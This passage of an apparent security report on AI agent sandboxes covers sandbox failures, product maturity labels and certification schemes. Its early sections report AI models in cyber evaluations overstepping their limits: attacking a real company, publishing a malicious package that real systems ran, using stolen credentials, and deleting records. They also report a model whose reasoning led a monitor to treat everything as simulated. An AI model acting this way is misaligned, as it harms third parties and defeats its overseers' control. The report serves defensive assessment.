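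The network guarantee in the first section makes the same sort of exception by allowing the agent to reach a package registry. If the registry's software had a flaw, the guarantee would still hold because the sandbox would connect only to approved hosts, but the agent could exploit the flaw to take over the registry and continue from there. To rule this out, an operator has to either assume that the agent cannot take over a permitted service or limit what that service can reach.

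After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so no model had to break a sandbox to reach the internet.

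Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

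Anthropic initially called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It revised this view in a later assessment, after researchers replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. The assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July account did not mention, and adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. To look for more incidents, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no others as serious.

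Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. Auto mode avoids this weakness by withholding the agent's explanations from the model that judges its actions.

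The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The incident therefore did not involve a failure of network controls.

All of these were evaluation setups, quite unlike ordinary deployments. The tasks required hacking, and the Claude models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a coding agent would attack anyone. The infrastructure failures generalise more easily, since companies also misconfigure networks and trust package proxies.

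### The causes compared

The table assigns each case to the cause that seems most important. Some of these choices are debatable. SharedRoot needed a kernel flaw as well as shared files, and the proxy at OpenAI was both a trusted component and the only permitted channel. The four Claude incidents count as one case because they share a cause and, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports, an evaluation partner.

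| Cause | Case | Outcome or status |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation mechanism | Antigravity: sandbox allowed whatever it did not list | Google downgraded the report |
| Isolation mechanism | Anthropic's sandbox runtime: no network limits without listed domains | Fixed |
| Isolation mechanism | Docker Sandboxes: name look-ups not filtered | Published June 2026 |
| Isolation mechanism | OpenShell: sandbox escape | Affects versions up to 0.0.33 |
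| Isolation mechanism | OpenShell: incomplete input check when creating sandboxes | Published August 2026 |
| Isolation mechanism | OpenShell: way around web-request rules | Published August 2026 |
| Configuration | NemoClaw: exposed model server | Fixed |
| Configuration | Cowork on macOS: SharedRoot | No specific fix, cloud now the default |
| Configuration | Claude evaluations: internet left open (four incidents) | New requirements for partners |
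| Trusted component outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI: Docker's background service | Fixed |
| Trusted component outside the sandbox | Cursor: Python interpreter in the project | Fixed |
| Trusted component outside the sandbox | Cursor: Git settings | Fixed |
| Trusted component outside the sandbox | Cursor: commands tied to events | Fixed |
| Trusted component outside the sandbox | Antigravity: editor tasks | Google downgraded the report |
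| Trusted component outside the sandbox | Claude Code: settings read before consent (three reports) | Fixed |
| Trusted component outside the sandbox | Cowork on Windows: host service | Anthropic does not consider it a security issue |
| Trusted component outside the sandbox | OpenAI evaluation: package proxy | Fixed |
| Permitted channel | Codex: command approved by name | Fixed |
| Permitted channel | Cowork: uploads to Anthropic's own domain | Fixed |
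| Permitted channel | Vercel Sandbox: leak through an approved server | No patch by 13 October 2026 |
| Permitted channel | OpenClaw in NVIDIA's sandbox: data leak (probable cause) | Published April 2026 |
| Permitted channel | AI Security Institute evaluation: deliberate internet access | Reported August 2026 |

Trusted components are the most common cause, with 8 of the 22 cases, but this ranking depends heavily on one firm's choice of research topic. Five of the eight come from Pillar, which was looking for that kind of problem. Without Pillar's series, isolation mechanisms are the most common cause, with five of the remaining 15 cases, followed by permitted channels with four and the other two causes, including trusted components, with three each.

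The main cause was something other than a failure of the isolation mechanism in 16 of the 22 cases, and in 10 of the 15 that remain without Pillar's. None of the 22 appears to involve a hypervisor flaw, although such flaws exist, including the KVM one mentioned earlier. In Anthropic's own products, too, the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor held up, and the flaws were in the parts Anthropic had built around them. An organisation that already runs its agents in virtual machines would probably gain more from examining its proxies, shared folders and host tools than from adopting a stronger boundary.

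### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Each of these cases shows that a certain kind of failure can happen in a real product or test environment, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many installations exist, how many attacks they face or how many failures go unreported. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly argues that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic "do not establish an industry pattern" but do end the debate over whether the risk is hypothetical.

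Anthropic's search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That total includes both runs in which the connection was open and runs in which it was closed. If only a few hundred had an open connection, the rate among those would be far higher. The models were also following instructions to break into something, which most agents never receive.

Selective reporting distorts the sample in other ways. Researchers earn attention, bounties and customers by finding flaws in well-known products, so Cursor and Claude appear often while obscure frameworks don't appear at all. Vendors that publish advisories look worse than vendors that fix problems quietly. OpenShell has three entries partly because NVIDIA has a process for publishing them.

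### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

The absence of reported vulnerabilities is strong evidence that a product is secure only if someone was likely to find and report them. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a product contains a serious flaw. If researchers are examining it so closely that they would have a 90% chance of finding and publishing such a flaw within a year, a year without reports lowers the probability of a flaw to about 9%. If hardly anyone is looking and the chance of finding and publishing it is only 10%, a year without reports lowers the probability only to about 47%.

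The same reasoning applies to incidents, because victims often don't notice them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with first revealing the intrusion by OpenAI's models. But Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected anything. The January incident stayed unknown until August, even though Anthropic had the full transcript and had already searched for such cases.

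Leaks through permitted channels are especially hard to detect. Anthropic notes that when hidden instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. In the Vercel case, the sandbox registered a normal connection to an approved server. If a company finds no leaks in a year of agent logs, that is weak evidence that none of this kind occurred, unless the company also recorded what the agents sent and somebody checked it.

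### What AI-driven discovery does to old test results

During 2026, AI models became able to find flaws that human reviewers had missed, and the number of discovered flaws surged. For example, Mythos Preview found such flaws in operating systems. OpenAI's models exploited another in Artifactory, which stood between them and the internet, though nobody had asked them to audit it.

Attackers don't need access to a leading laboratory's unreleased models for this kind of work. Vercel found that Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, was better than Claude Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities in application code and had no effective safeguards against offensive use. When a Vercel employee had it try to break out of Vercel Sandbox, it failed, although it mapped the parts of the guest kernel that an attacker could reach and followed several possible routes to higher privileges. This result is mildly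 reassuring, but it covers only one model on one occasion, and the flaw that AIR found in the same product's network filter became public after the test.

Older security tests were limited by the skill and patience of the people who did them. If a team of experts spent two weeks on a sandbox in 2025 and found nothing, that meant any flaws were hard to find. Models have made flaws much easier to find, so the same sandbox may now be easy to break even though its code hasn't changed. Published fixes further weaken installations that haven't been updated, because attackers can learn from each fix what to look for in older releases.

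The surge also makes a rising number of vulnerabilities harder to interpret. A product with 30 published flaws this year and three last year may have become worse, or its developers may have started searching it with current models. In the second case, buyers have more reason to trust it than before, provided that the developers fix what they find and the fixes reach running systems. A clean test report from 2025 gives buyers much less reason to trust a product, because it is very weak evidence that the product can withstand an attacker at the end of 2026.

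## Reference implementations, previews and supported products

Finding a flaw protects users only if somebody fixes it in the version they run. The release terms determine whether anyone has promised to do that, and publishers summarise those terms in maturity labels such as "alpha", "developer preview" and "generally available". These labels mainly describe what the publisher will do for users and are only indirect evidence of code quality. To assess a label, a buyer can ask who fixes flaws, how fast, in which versions and with what warranty, and whether outsiders reviewed anything before the publisher applied it.

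A reference implementation is working code or a design that someone publishes to show how to build something, without promising that it is fit for use. A supported product comes with a contract that usually obliges the vendor to respond within a stated time and to fix certain versions until a stated date, but seldom to pay for all the damage a flaw causes. A preview may later become a supported product, but until then its publisher usually commits to very little.

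Between March and December 2026, OpenShell appeared under all sorts of labels, some of which seem to contradict each other.

### The alpha releases

NVIDIA (2026) released NemoClaw on 16 March as an alpha "reference stack". At the end of May, NVIDIA still described it in the README as "not production-ready" and warned that its behaviour could change without notice. In the documentation, NVIDIA (2026) told users, "Do not use this software in production environments."

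NVIDIA accepted some responsibility. It asked people to report flaws privately to its security team, and it has since patched serious ones in both NemoClaw and OpenShell. But the README sets no deadline for fixes and doesn't list which versions will receive them, so customers can't hold NVIDIA to its record of patching. NVIDIA had also tested NemoClaw on only a few platforms. Docker on Linux was the main one, and the Mac and Windows setups were "tested with limitations".

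OpenShell also had an alpha label. NVIDIA described it as "proof-of-life: one developer, one environment, one gateway" and was still building towards multi-tenant use. A company whose fifty developers shared one gateway was therefore outside the intended use, however well the sandbox contained each agent. Version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, prevented gateways from starting unless the operator had configured authentication, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*. This implies that earlier gateways could start without it, even though the gateway controls what each user may do.

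A week later, version 0.1.7 updated some vulnerable dependencies and switched the audit log to a new format, which broke setups that read the old one. Anyone who installed it for the security updates had to adapt their log tools. Vendors of supported products often avoid this by adding security fixes to an older version.

NemoClaw's current status is less clear. NVIDIA's product page describes it as "a collection of open blueprints" that takes teams from a prototype to "governed deployment", and NVIDIA's *Explore and Build Claws* offers a free course to people ready to take what they have built "to production". NVIDIA's *NemoClaw*, an undated later README, still uses the term "reference stack" but directs new users to Agent Configs, the focus of all future development. Existing users get a migration guide and an assurance that the old version "remains available", but this is not a promise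 to keep fixing it. None of this commits NVIDIA to supporting NemoClaw in production, so an organisation that wants to use it there should ask NVIDIA whether the March warning still applies.

### Red Hat's Developer Preview

Red Hat announced version 3.5 of its AI products on 10 September, with OpenShell included as a Developer Preview. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Developer Preview features*, such features are "not supported by Red Hat in any way", and customers must not use them for production or business-critical work. The features have received limited testing, may lack documentation and may be removed at any time. Customers may be able to send feedback, but Red Hat does not commit to a response time.

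Red Hat calls the preview the first step towards making OpenShell's protections a standard feature of its platform. It lists network namespaces among those protections, a method OpenShell used to isolate the network before version 0.1.x. The preview therefore probably contains an older release than the one NVIDIA's current guides describe. Red Hat also builds its own OpenShell images, so preview users get NVIDIA's fixes only after Red Hat rebuilds the images.

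### The reference architecture

*Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces NVIDIA's October announcement of the OpenShell Reference Architecture. The announcement describes "full-stack, industrial-scale infrastructure" that combines OpenShell with NVIDIA's processors and network cards and runs on operating systems from Canonical, SUSE, Red Hat and Microsoft. A reader could easily conclude from this description that OpenShell had left the preview stage.

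An architecture is a plan for combining parts, and each part is still covered only by its own supplier's terms. A company can run a sandbox that nobody is obliged to fix on hardware under warranty and a supported operating system. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Red Hat have published templates for their own products, but that the cost and management effort currently look considerable. A template saves design work, but the customer still has to build the system and keep it running.

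Readers can also easily misunderstand the label "verified", which Canonical applied to an OpenShell package for Ubuntu in June. In Canonical's software store, verification normally concerns the publisher's identity, so the label indicates that the package comes from NVIDIA. In the same announcement, *Securing AI agent workflows on Ubuntu with the new NVIDIA OpenShell snap* (2026), Canonical calls OpenShell "fast-moving software".

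### What "Sandbox" means at a foundation

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) is the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes and related open-source projects. On 10 November, CNCF (2026) welcomed OpenShell into its entry tier, called "Sandbox". The name refers to a place for experiments, not to isolation. CNCF describes projects in this tier as experimental and "not yet widely tested in production". The next tier, Incubating, is for projects that a small number of users run successfully in production. The highest, Graduated, is for projects that CNCF considers stable, widely adopted and ready for production.

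gVisor is entering the same tier. Google published it in 2018, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among its users, as Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, point out. So an isolation layer with eight years of public history is at the same level as a runtime less than a year old. The tier reflects how far a project has progressed within the foundation. CNCF accepted gVisor three weeks after Google applied, and this kind of admission review is separate from the security assessments that foundations also arrange.

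A donation does change who controls the project. Barkley (2026) writes in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that the organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it. Perot and Chen describe an equivalent change at gVisor, where maintainers from outside Google will get the right to merge changes, and voting by organisation will later prevent Google from deciding alone. Shared control reduces the risk that one company abandons a project or takes it in a direction that others can't follow. The OpenShell announcement does not include NemoClaw, whose development NVIDIA could redirect to Agent Configs on its own.

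A donation doesn't entitle users to fixes. OpenShell's Apache 2.0 licence disclaims all warranties and leaves users to decide whether the software is appropriate for them. Kubernetes, a Graduated project, uses the same licence, so these terms don't indicate poor quality. The licence also lets anyone sell support or a warranty, which is how open-source code usually becomes a supported product.

### Adoption by other companies

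On 1 December, NVIDIA named ten American companies that had adopted OpenShell, among them CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow. "Adopted" can mean anything from a trial to use at the core of a product sold under contract, so customers have to read their vendor's terms. Red Hat, which IBM owns, had told its customers in September not to use OpenShell in production.

Wide adoption of a product is evidence that it is secure only to the extent that adopters examine its code, report what they find and run it much as the buyer would. They may instead have chosen it because others did. Linux runs on a large share of the world's servers, yet the kernel flaw in Red Hat's trial had survived in it for nine years. Large companies also tend to modify what they adopt. Google and some others, for example, run gVisor with performance patches to the Linux kernel that ordinary users don't have. Barkley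 reports that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell and that the project has received tens of thousands of contributions. That much activity makes the project less likely to be abandoned, but any of the contributions could have introduced a flaw.

Low adoption isn't very informative either. Perot and Chen attribute gVisor's slow uptake partly to auditors who treat virtualisation as a proxy for security, and partly to the risk of depending on a project that Google controlled.

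| Label (2026) | Who fixes flaws | Speed and versions promised | Warranty | Outside review the label requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw, alpha (March) | NVIDIA, which accepts private reports | None | None | None |
| OpenShell, Developer Preview (September) | Red Hat makes no commitment | None | None | None |
| OpenShell Reference Architecture (October) | The supplier of each part | Depends on the part | Depends on the part | None |
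| OpenShell, CNCF Sandbox (November) | The project's maintainers | None | None | Review of the application to join |
| Vendor integrations (December) | The vendor, if its contract covers OpenShell | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | None |

### How responsibility reaches the user

Apache Magpie is a framework that lets Apache Software Foundation projects use agents for maintenance work. Its threat model excludes the sandbox of the harness it runs on: "Magpie configures it and relies on it; defects in it are the harness vendor's". It also excludes the model provider's infrastructure. *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) describes an opt-in, layered secure setup for Apache projects that handle sensitive material, such as unpublished vulnerabilities.

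NVIDIA places a similar burden on NemoClaw's users. It provides NemoClaw "AS IS" and makes the user "solely responsible" for verifying the security, integrity and suitability of the third-party software that the installer fetches. Few users could carry out this check, since the sandbox image alone is about 2.4 gigabytes compressed. An automated installation can also accept the third-party terms through a setting, without anyone reading them.

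Suppose a project uses Magpie with Claude Code for the bug-report task, inside Red Hat's preview of OpenShell, and the agent reads a file it should not have seen. Magpie's developers would refer the project to Anthropic. Anthropic might answer that the agent used the file tool, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover. NVIDIA gave no warranty, and Red Hat does not support the preview. These responses would be reasonable, since Magpie's developers can't repair Anthropic's code and NVIDIA can't know what a user's policy file was supposed to prohibit. But none of the four has committed to checking that Magpie's settings have the intended effect in the installed version of Claude Code, or that OpenShell's file rules cover the file access that Claude Code's sandbox doesn't. The project has to check this itself, though it probably knows the least about these components.

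### The case for open reference code

Barkley argues that the donation lets the community "build, inspect and improve" OpenShell. There is good evidence for this. Red Hat could run OpenShell against a real kernel exploit and publish the scripts, and anyone can measure which actions OpenShell checks. Outsiders also find flaws in closed products, as Armadin did in Claude Cowork, but they work without the source code, and buyers mostly depend on what the vendor discloses. A closed product with a full support contract may therefore have less public evidence behind it than an alpha release with no contract.

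Reference code can also have stricter defaults than a commercial product. Anthropic publishes a harness for finding and patching vulnerabilities that it calls "a reference, not a product". The harness's autonomous pipeline runs the code it is examining, so it won't start outside a gVisor sandbox unless the user explicitly overrides this. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, by default continues without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

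The main weakness of the argument is that being allowed to inspect code doesn't mean anyone has inspected it, least of all the release a particular organisation runs. An organisation can now have an AI model review that exact release, but so can attackers. Openness then helps defenders only if fixes arrive before attacks, and none of the labels in the table guarantees that.

### What the deployer still has to establish

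An organisation that wants to put OpenShell into production under any of these labels still has to find out:

- which OpenShell release it is running, including one that came bundled with NemoClaw or a Red Hat product, and whether anyone still fixes it
- how it will learn of a new flaw, and how quickly it can install a fix that changes other things as well
- whether the publisher has tested OpenShell on its platform
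- whether users with different rights can safely share one gateway
- whether the settings of each layer do what the organisation intended once all the layers run together
- which vendor, if any, owes it a fix under contract
- what it will do if the publisher moves development elsewhere.

A support contract can settle some of these points, such as which versions receive fixes and who has to provide them. Only a test of the assembled stack can show whether the layers work together as intended, because that depends on the organisation's own policies, credentials and tools.

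## Certificates, audits and standards

Few deployers can test every layer of a stack themselves, so many look for a certificate from someone who has. But vendors use the word "certified" whether the assessor examined a product, the way a company works, a system as one organisation runs it, or how a particular agent behaves under attack. A good result in one kind of assessment is weak evidence of a good result in another.

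### What assessors examine

| Object | Scheme | Who assesses | Evidence | How long the result lasts | What ends it or falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Common Criteria | A licensed laboratory, under government supervision | Security claims, design documents, user guidance, tests | Usually five years on the public list | Revocation after a serious flaw; other versions and configurations |
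| Product | FIPS 140-3 | An accredited laboratory, then the US and Canadian governments | Design, code and tests of one cryptographic module | Usually five years | Changes to the module; use outside its approved mode |
| Organisation | SOC 2 | An accounting firm | Policies, records and samples of past work | No formal expiry, but customers usually expect a new report each year | Anything after the period the report covers |
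| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | Documents, then how the processes work in practice | Three years | Failure to pass the annual surveillance audits |
| Deployed system | NIST's risk framework, and FedRAMP for cloud services | Assessors, then a responsible official | Security plan, test results, list of unfixed weaknesses | A fixed term, or as long as monitoring satisfies the official | Significant changes; risks the official no longer accepts |
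| An agent's behaviour | AIUC-1 | An accredited auditor, then AIUC | Code, configuration, logs, adversarial prompts | 12 months | A missed three-monthly retest; agents outside the stated scope |

In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a service provider's controls against criteria for security and, if the provider chooses, for matters such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For example, the auditor might check that the provider closed the accounts of a sample of former employees. These checks matter to customers whose data the provider holds, but an auditor can complete the examination without attacking the sandbox.

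ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how organisations manage AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which auditors first review documents and the design of the management system, then check how well the system works. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets extra requirements for the bodies that do these audits. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate probably has someone responsible for assessing the risks of its agents, but that person may still have accepted a sandbox that fails open.

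FIPS 140-3 covers only cryptographic modules. A policy proxy that uses a validated module encrypts its connections with tested code, but it can still send a secret to the wrong host. Buyers often see FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria together, partly because the US Common Criteria scheme expects products to have validated cryptography before evaluation starts, according to Keyfactor's *ISO/IEC 15408 (Common Criteria)*.

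Authorisation of a deployed system comes closest to what an operator of agents needs. Under the Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which federal agencies use, assessors test a system's controls and a senior official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The decision covers the policies, credentials and settings that a product certificate leaves out. FedRAMP applies similar methods to cloud services so that agencies can share evidence about a service, but each agency decides whether to authorise its own use. An agency that runs an agent on an authorised cloud service therefore has good evidence about the cloud service but still has to assess the agent.

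### How Common Criteria works

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. In its general model (Common Criteria, 2022), controls are correct if they work as claimed, and sufficient if they would counter the threats when working as claimed. OpenShell's supervisor was correct but insufficient when it forwarded the comment that leaked private code.

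An evaluation depends on a few defined terms:

- The target of evaluation is what the laboratory examines. It can be a whole product, part of one, or several products together.
- The security target is the document in which the developer states the threats, the security requirements, the assumptions and the exact boundary of the target of evaluation.
- The evaluated configuration is the set of options under which the product has to meet its requirements. Some options can break a requirement, so the guidance for a certified product often allows fewer settings than the ordinary manual.
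- The operational environment is everything outside the boundary. The security target has to state what it assumes about this environment.
- A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, such as operating systems. A developer can claim that its product conforms to a profile.

These terms correspond closely to the form of guarantee in the first section. The requirements are the property P, the threats describe the adversary T, the evaluated configuration is C, and the assumptions are A. Unlike any maturity label, Common Criteria requires a developer to write down all four before certification.

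The boundary of the evaluation deserves the most attention, because a vendor could submit only its policy proxy and leave out the gateway that controls who may change the policy. The standard permits this but states that nobody should present an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product.

### What the assurance levels measure

Many Common Criteria certificates state an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. Common Criteria (2022) defines each level by the evidence evaluators must examine, and ISO (2026) keeps all seven in the latest edition.

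| Level | What evaluators examine beyond the level below | Attacker the product has to resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | User guidance, a basic specification, independent tests, publicly known flaws | Not specified |
| EAL2 | A basic design, the developer's own tests, a vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, security of the development environment | Basic |
| EAL4 | A modular design, source code | Enhanced-basic |
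| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions, a well-structured architecture | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of selected security policies, a layered and simple design | High |
| EAL7 | Formal descriptions that evaluators can compare with each other, confirmation of all the developer's tests | High |

Common Criteria evaluation assurance levels (EALs) measure how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how much protection it provides. The developer chooses which security functions are evaluated, unless a protection profile dictates them. A product could reach EAL4 for its login procedure even if its isolation was never evaluated.

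Common Criteria's *Certified Products* lists the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. Singapore certified its versions 3_1 and 3_10 in March 2020 at EAL4+, where the plus sign means that evaluators did some work beyond what that level requires. The Netherlands certified what appear to be the same two versions at EAL7+ in September 2023. If the hardware had not changed, the second certificate gave buyers much better reasons to believe that the diode worked, but did not make it any better at blocking data.

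The level is still some evidence of strength, because from EAL2 upwards the evaluators analyse vulnerabilities with a particular kind of attacker in mind. But a higher level doesn't always mean a stronger attacker, since evaluators assume the same attacker at EAL2 as at EAL3, and the same at EAL6 as at EAL7.

Agent runtimes are unlikely to reach the top of the scale soon. According to the standard, EAL4 is probably the highest level that a developer can afford to add to an existing product line. EAL7 is practical only for products with narrow security functions, such as a data diode, which excludes an agent runtime that parses web requests, manages credentials and supports four kinds of isolation. Even EAL7 requires a formal presentation only of the high-level design, whereas seL4's proofs extend to the C code.

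Under the international recognition arrangement, other member countries treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2 unless the product conforms to a jointly developed protection profile.

### A certified operating system under OpenShell

Suppose an organisation runs the bug-report agent in OpenShell, using Docker on a server with Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 9.4. The operating system has a Common Criteria certificate, and the organisation wants to know how much of the certificate applies to the agent.

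The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, describes the evaluation in its *Validation Report for the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4* (2025). A commercial laboratory tested RHEL 9.4 against a protection profile for operating systems between July and October 2024, and validators from MITRE and Johns Hopkins University reviewed its work. The evaluation found that RHEL 9.4 conforms to the profile but did not assign it an EAL.

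| Claim about the stack | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A process cannot read files that its user has no permission to read | Yes | File access controls were part of the evaluation |
| The server starts an unaltered kernel | Yes | Secure Boot was part of the evaluation |
| The server installs only system updates with valid signatures | Yes | Signature checks were part of the evaluation |
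| Landlock keeps the agent away from the key file | Only if the security target includes Landlock | NIAP's summary of the evaluated functions does not mention it |
| The agent cannot escape from its container | No | NIAP's summary does not mention containers, and the laboratory looked only for obvious flaws |
| The agent can connect only to the hosts on the list | No | OpenShell is outside the boundary |
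| No private code reaches a public comment | No | Neither product claims this |

The first row is useful because OpenShell runs the agent as an ordinary user, so one of its restrictions depends on the same file permissions that the laboratory tested. The assumptions also don't exclude a hijacked agent. Users are assumed not to be hostile, but the assumptions allow for malicious software that could act as the user, and requirements for confining that software remain in scope.

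Even these claims hold only for the evaluated configuration. NIAP names one build of RHEL and three hardware platforms: certain Intel Xeon servers, IBM's z16 and IBM's Power10. The certificate therefore does not cover systems with AMD processors. It probably does not cover a system that lets a coding agent work normally either. The evaluated configuration runs only programs on a list of trusted applications, and a coding agent constantly writes and runs new programs, so the operator would have to relax the list. OpenShell 0.1.x also does not start without version 3 of Landlock. If the certified build lacks it, the operator cannot use that build with the current OpenShell.

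Security updates create the same conflict. NIAP states that the evaluation covers only the identified version "and not any earlier or later versions". The kernel flaw in Red Hat's trial of OpenShell had been in Linux for nine years before anyone found it, so it was already there when the laboratory tested RHEL 9.4. An evaluation limited to flaws that take little skill to exploit had almost no chance of finding it. Installing the patch is the right choice, but the operator is then running a version that the laboratory did not test, so the certificate is no longer direct evidence about the running kernel.

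A certified hypervisor would support a more useful claim, because it separates the agent's whole machine from the company's other systems. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), certified version 8.0g of the VMware ESXi hypervisor at EAL4, with an added requirement for how the developer handles reported flaws. In July, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, IPA (2026), listed a US certificate for ESXi 8.0 Update 3e, which conforms to a protection profile. So "certified ESXi" can mean either of two releases that laboratories evaluated against different requirements.

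If the organisation runs the whole agent stack in a virtual machine on one of these releases, the certified claims about isolation between machines still apply, even if the agent takes over its guest kernel. The certificate does not cover what OpenShell does inside that machine. In Red Hat's trial, secrets left the virtual machine that had no network filter, and certifying the hypervisor would not have prevented this.

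Common Criteria also has packages for products built from several components, but they apply only to components that have each passed an evaluation or are going through one. An operator therefore can't use them to extend the operating system's certificate to an unevaluated runtime.

NVIDIA has taken an isolation product through this process. NSCIB, the Dutch certification scheme, published a report on its evaluation of NVIDIA's DRIVE OS Virtualization Software, version 6.0.9.3.1, a hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart in cars. The certificate doesn't cover OpenShell, although it shows that OpenShell's developer has relevant experience. A buyer whose vendor describes an agent sandbox or guardrail as certified should ask for the certificate number and the security target, then check that the version and boundary they specify match what the vendor is selling.

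### Delay and expiry

Evaluations are slow compared with the pace of agent software. The *Rapporto di Certificazione* (2026) from Italy's Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale dates the certificate for Nutanix Cloud Platform 6.8 to 23 February 2026. The administration guides that Nutanix lists for that version are from May 2024, 21 months earlier. If NVIDIA had submitted OpenShell for certification when it released NemoClaw in March 2026, and the process took as long, the certificate would arrive in December 2027. It would cover a proxy inside the agent's sandbox, a design that NVIDIA has already abandoned.

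RHEL 9.4 took less time, about seven months from the start of testing to the validation report. That would still be too slow for OpenShell, which had two releases within about a week in the autumn.

The international body that maintains the standard limits certificate listings to five years, but this limit is not a prediction about security. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) calls the five years "administrative validity" and explains that a certificate is technically valid only when the certification body issues it, because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. After that, users have to judge for themselves whether the product is still suitable. A developer can extend the listing if the product passes a re-assessment against current attacks. A certification body can also end the listing early by revoking the certificate over a vulnerability in the certified version, as jtsec's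 *I already have my Common Criteria certified product, now what?* explains.

Some certificates are listed for less time than others. According to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, the US certificate for RHEL 9.0 ran for two years and ended in January 2026. BSI's certificate for ESXi runs until 24 February 2031.

AI makes the technical limit much more important. When evaluators rate an attacker as "basic" or "moderate", they consider factors such as the time and expertise an attack takes, and models have sharply reduced both. A product can therefore fall below the level of resistance stated on its certificate even if its code hasn't changed.

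### The case for certification

Despite these problems, certification has advantages over a vendor's own description. In the US scheme, government-appointed validators review the laboratory's work, although the laboratory still has a reason to be lenient because the developer pays it. The developer also has to commit to a boundary for what is evaluated. NIAP tells readers which functions nobody assessed, which version the result covers and which kinds of flaw the laboratory did not look for. A buyer learns more about RHEL's limits from NIAP's few pages than about OpenShell's from NVIDIA's statement that "every action passes through policy enforcement".

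Apart from delay, critics' main complaint is that certification rewards paperwork, which is partly justified. Much of the work at the higher levels is checking that documents agree with each other, and an organisation can pass the first stage of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit on documents and design alone. The most useful documents can also be secret. NIAP bases its public report on a test report and a technical report, both proprietary, so buyers learn that RHEL passed every test but can't repeat the tests. Red Hat's small trial of OpenShell is easier to check because anyone can run the published scripts.

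Documents sometimes matter more than tests, though. A careful reader can notice that a security target omits name look-ups from its network claims, a gap that Docker Sandboxes had. Tests of the claims the developer did make would miss it.

Certificates are probably most useful for the narrow, slow-changing parts of a stack, such as the hypervisor, the cryptography and perhaps the operating system. They suit the agent runtime less well, and they can't cover the policy file, because each organisation writes its own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security similarly calls certified products only one aspect of an overall risk assessment.

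Regulators may come to rely less on one-off assessments. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. NIST says the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating for the security of AI systems.

### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a newer standard that tries to address the mismatch in speed. Its owner, AIUC, certifies AI agents for security, safety and reliability. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate is valid for 12 months, but keeping it requires technical tests at least every three months. Certification takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, and AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

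Sensiba, an audit firm that offers these assessments, reports that an accredited auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. The tests look for problems including prompt injection, unsafe tool use and data leaks. The assessment addresses an agent operator's concerns much more directly than a SOC 2 report does. The certificate applies to particular agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an assessment begins by defining which agent systems are in scope, and organisations with many agents typically start with the riskiest.

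Passing a certification or audit test has the same statistical limits as any other guardrail test result, and it may be weak evidence that an agent can resist adaptive attackers. A buyer should ask who wrote the test prompts and whether the writers adapted to the agent's defences, because these matter more than the number of prompts.

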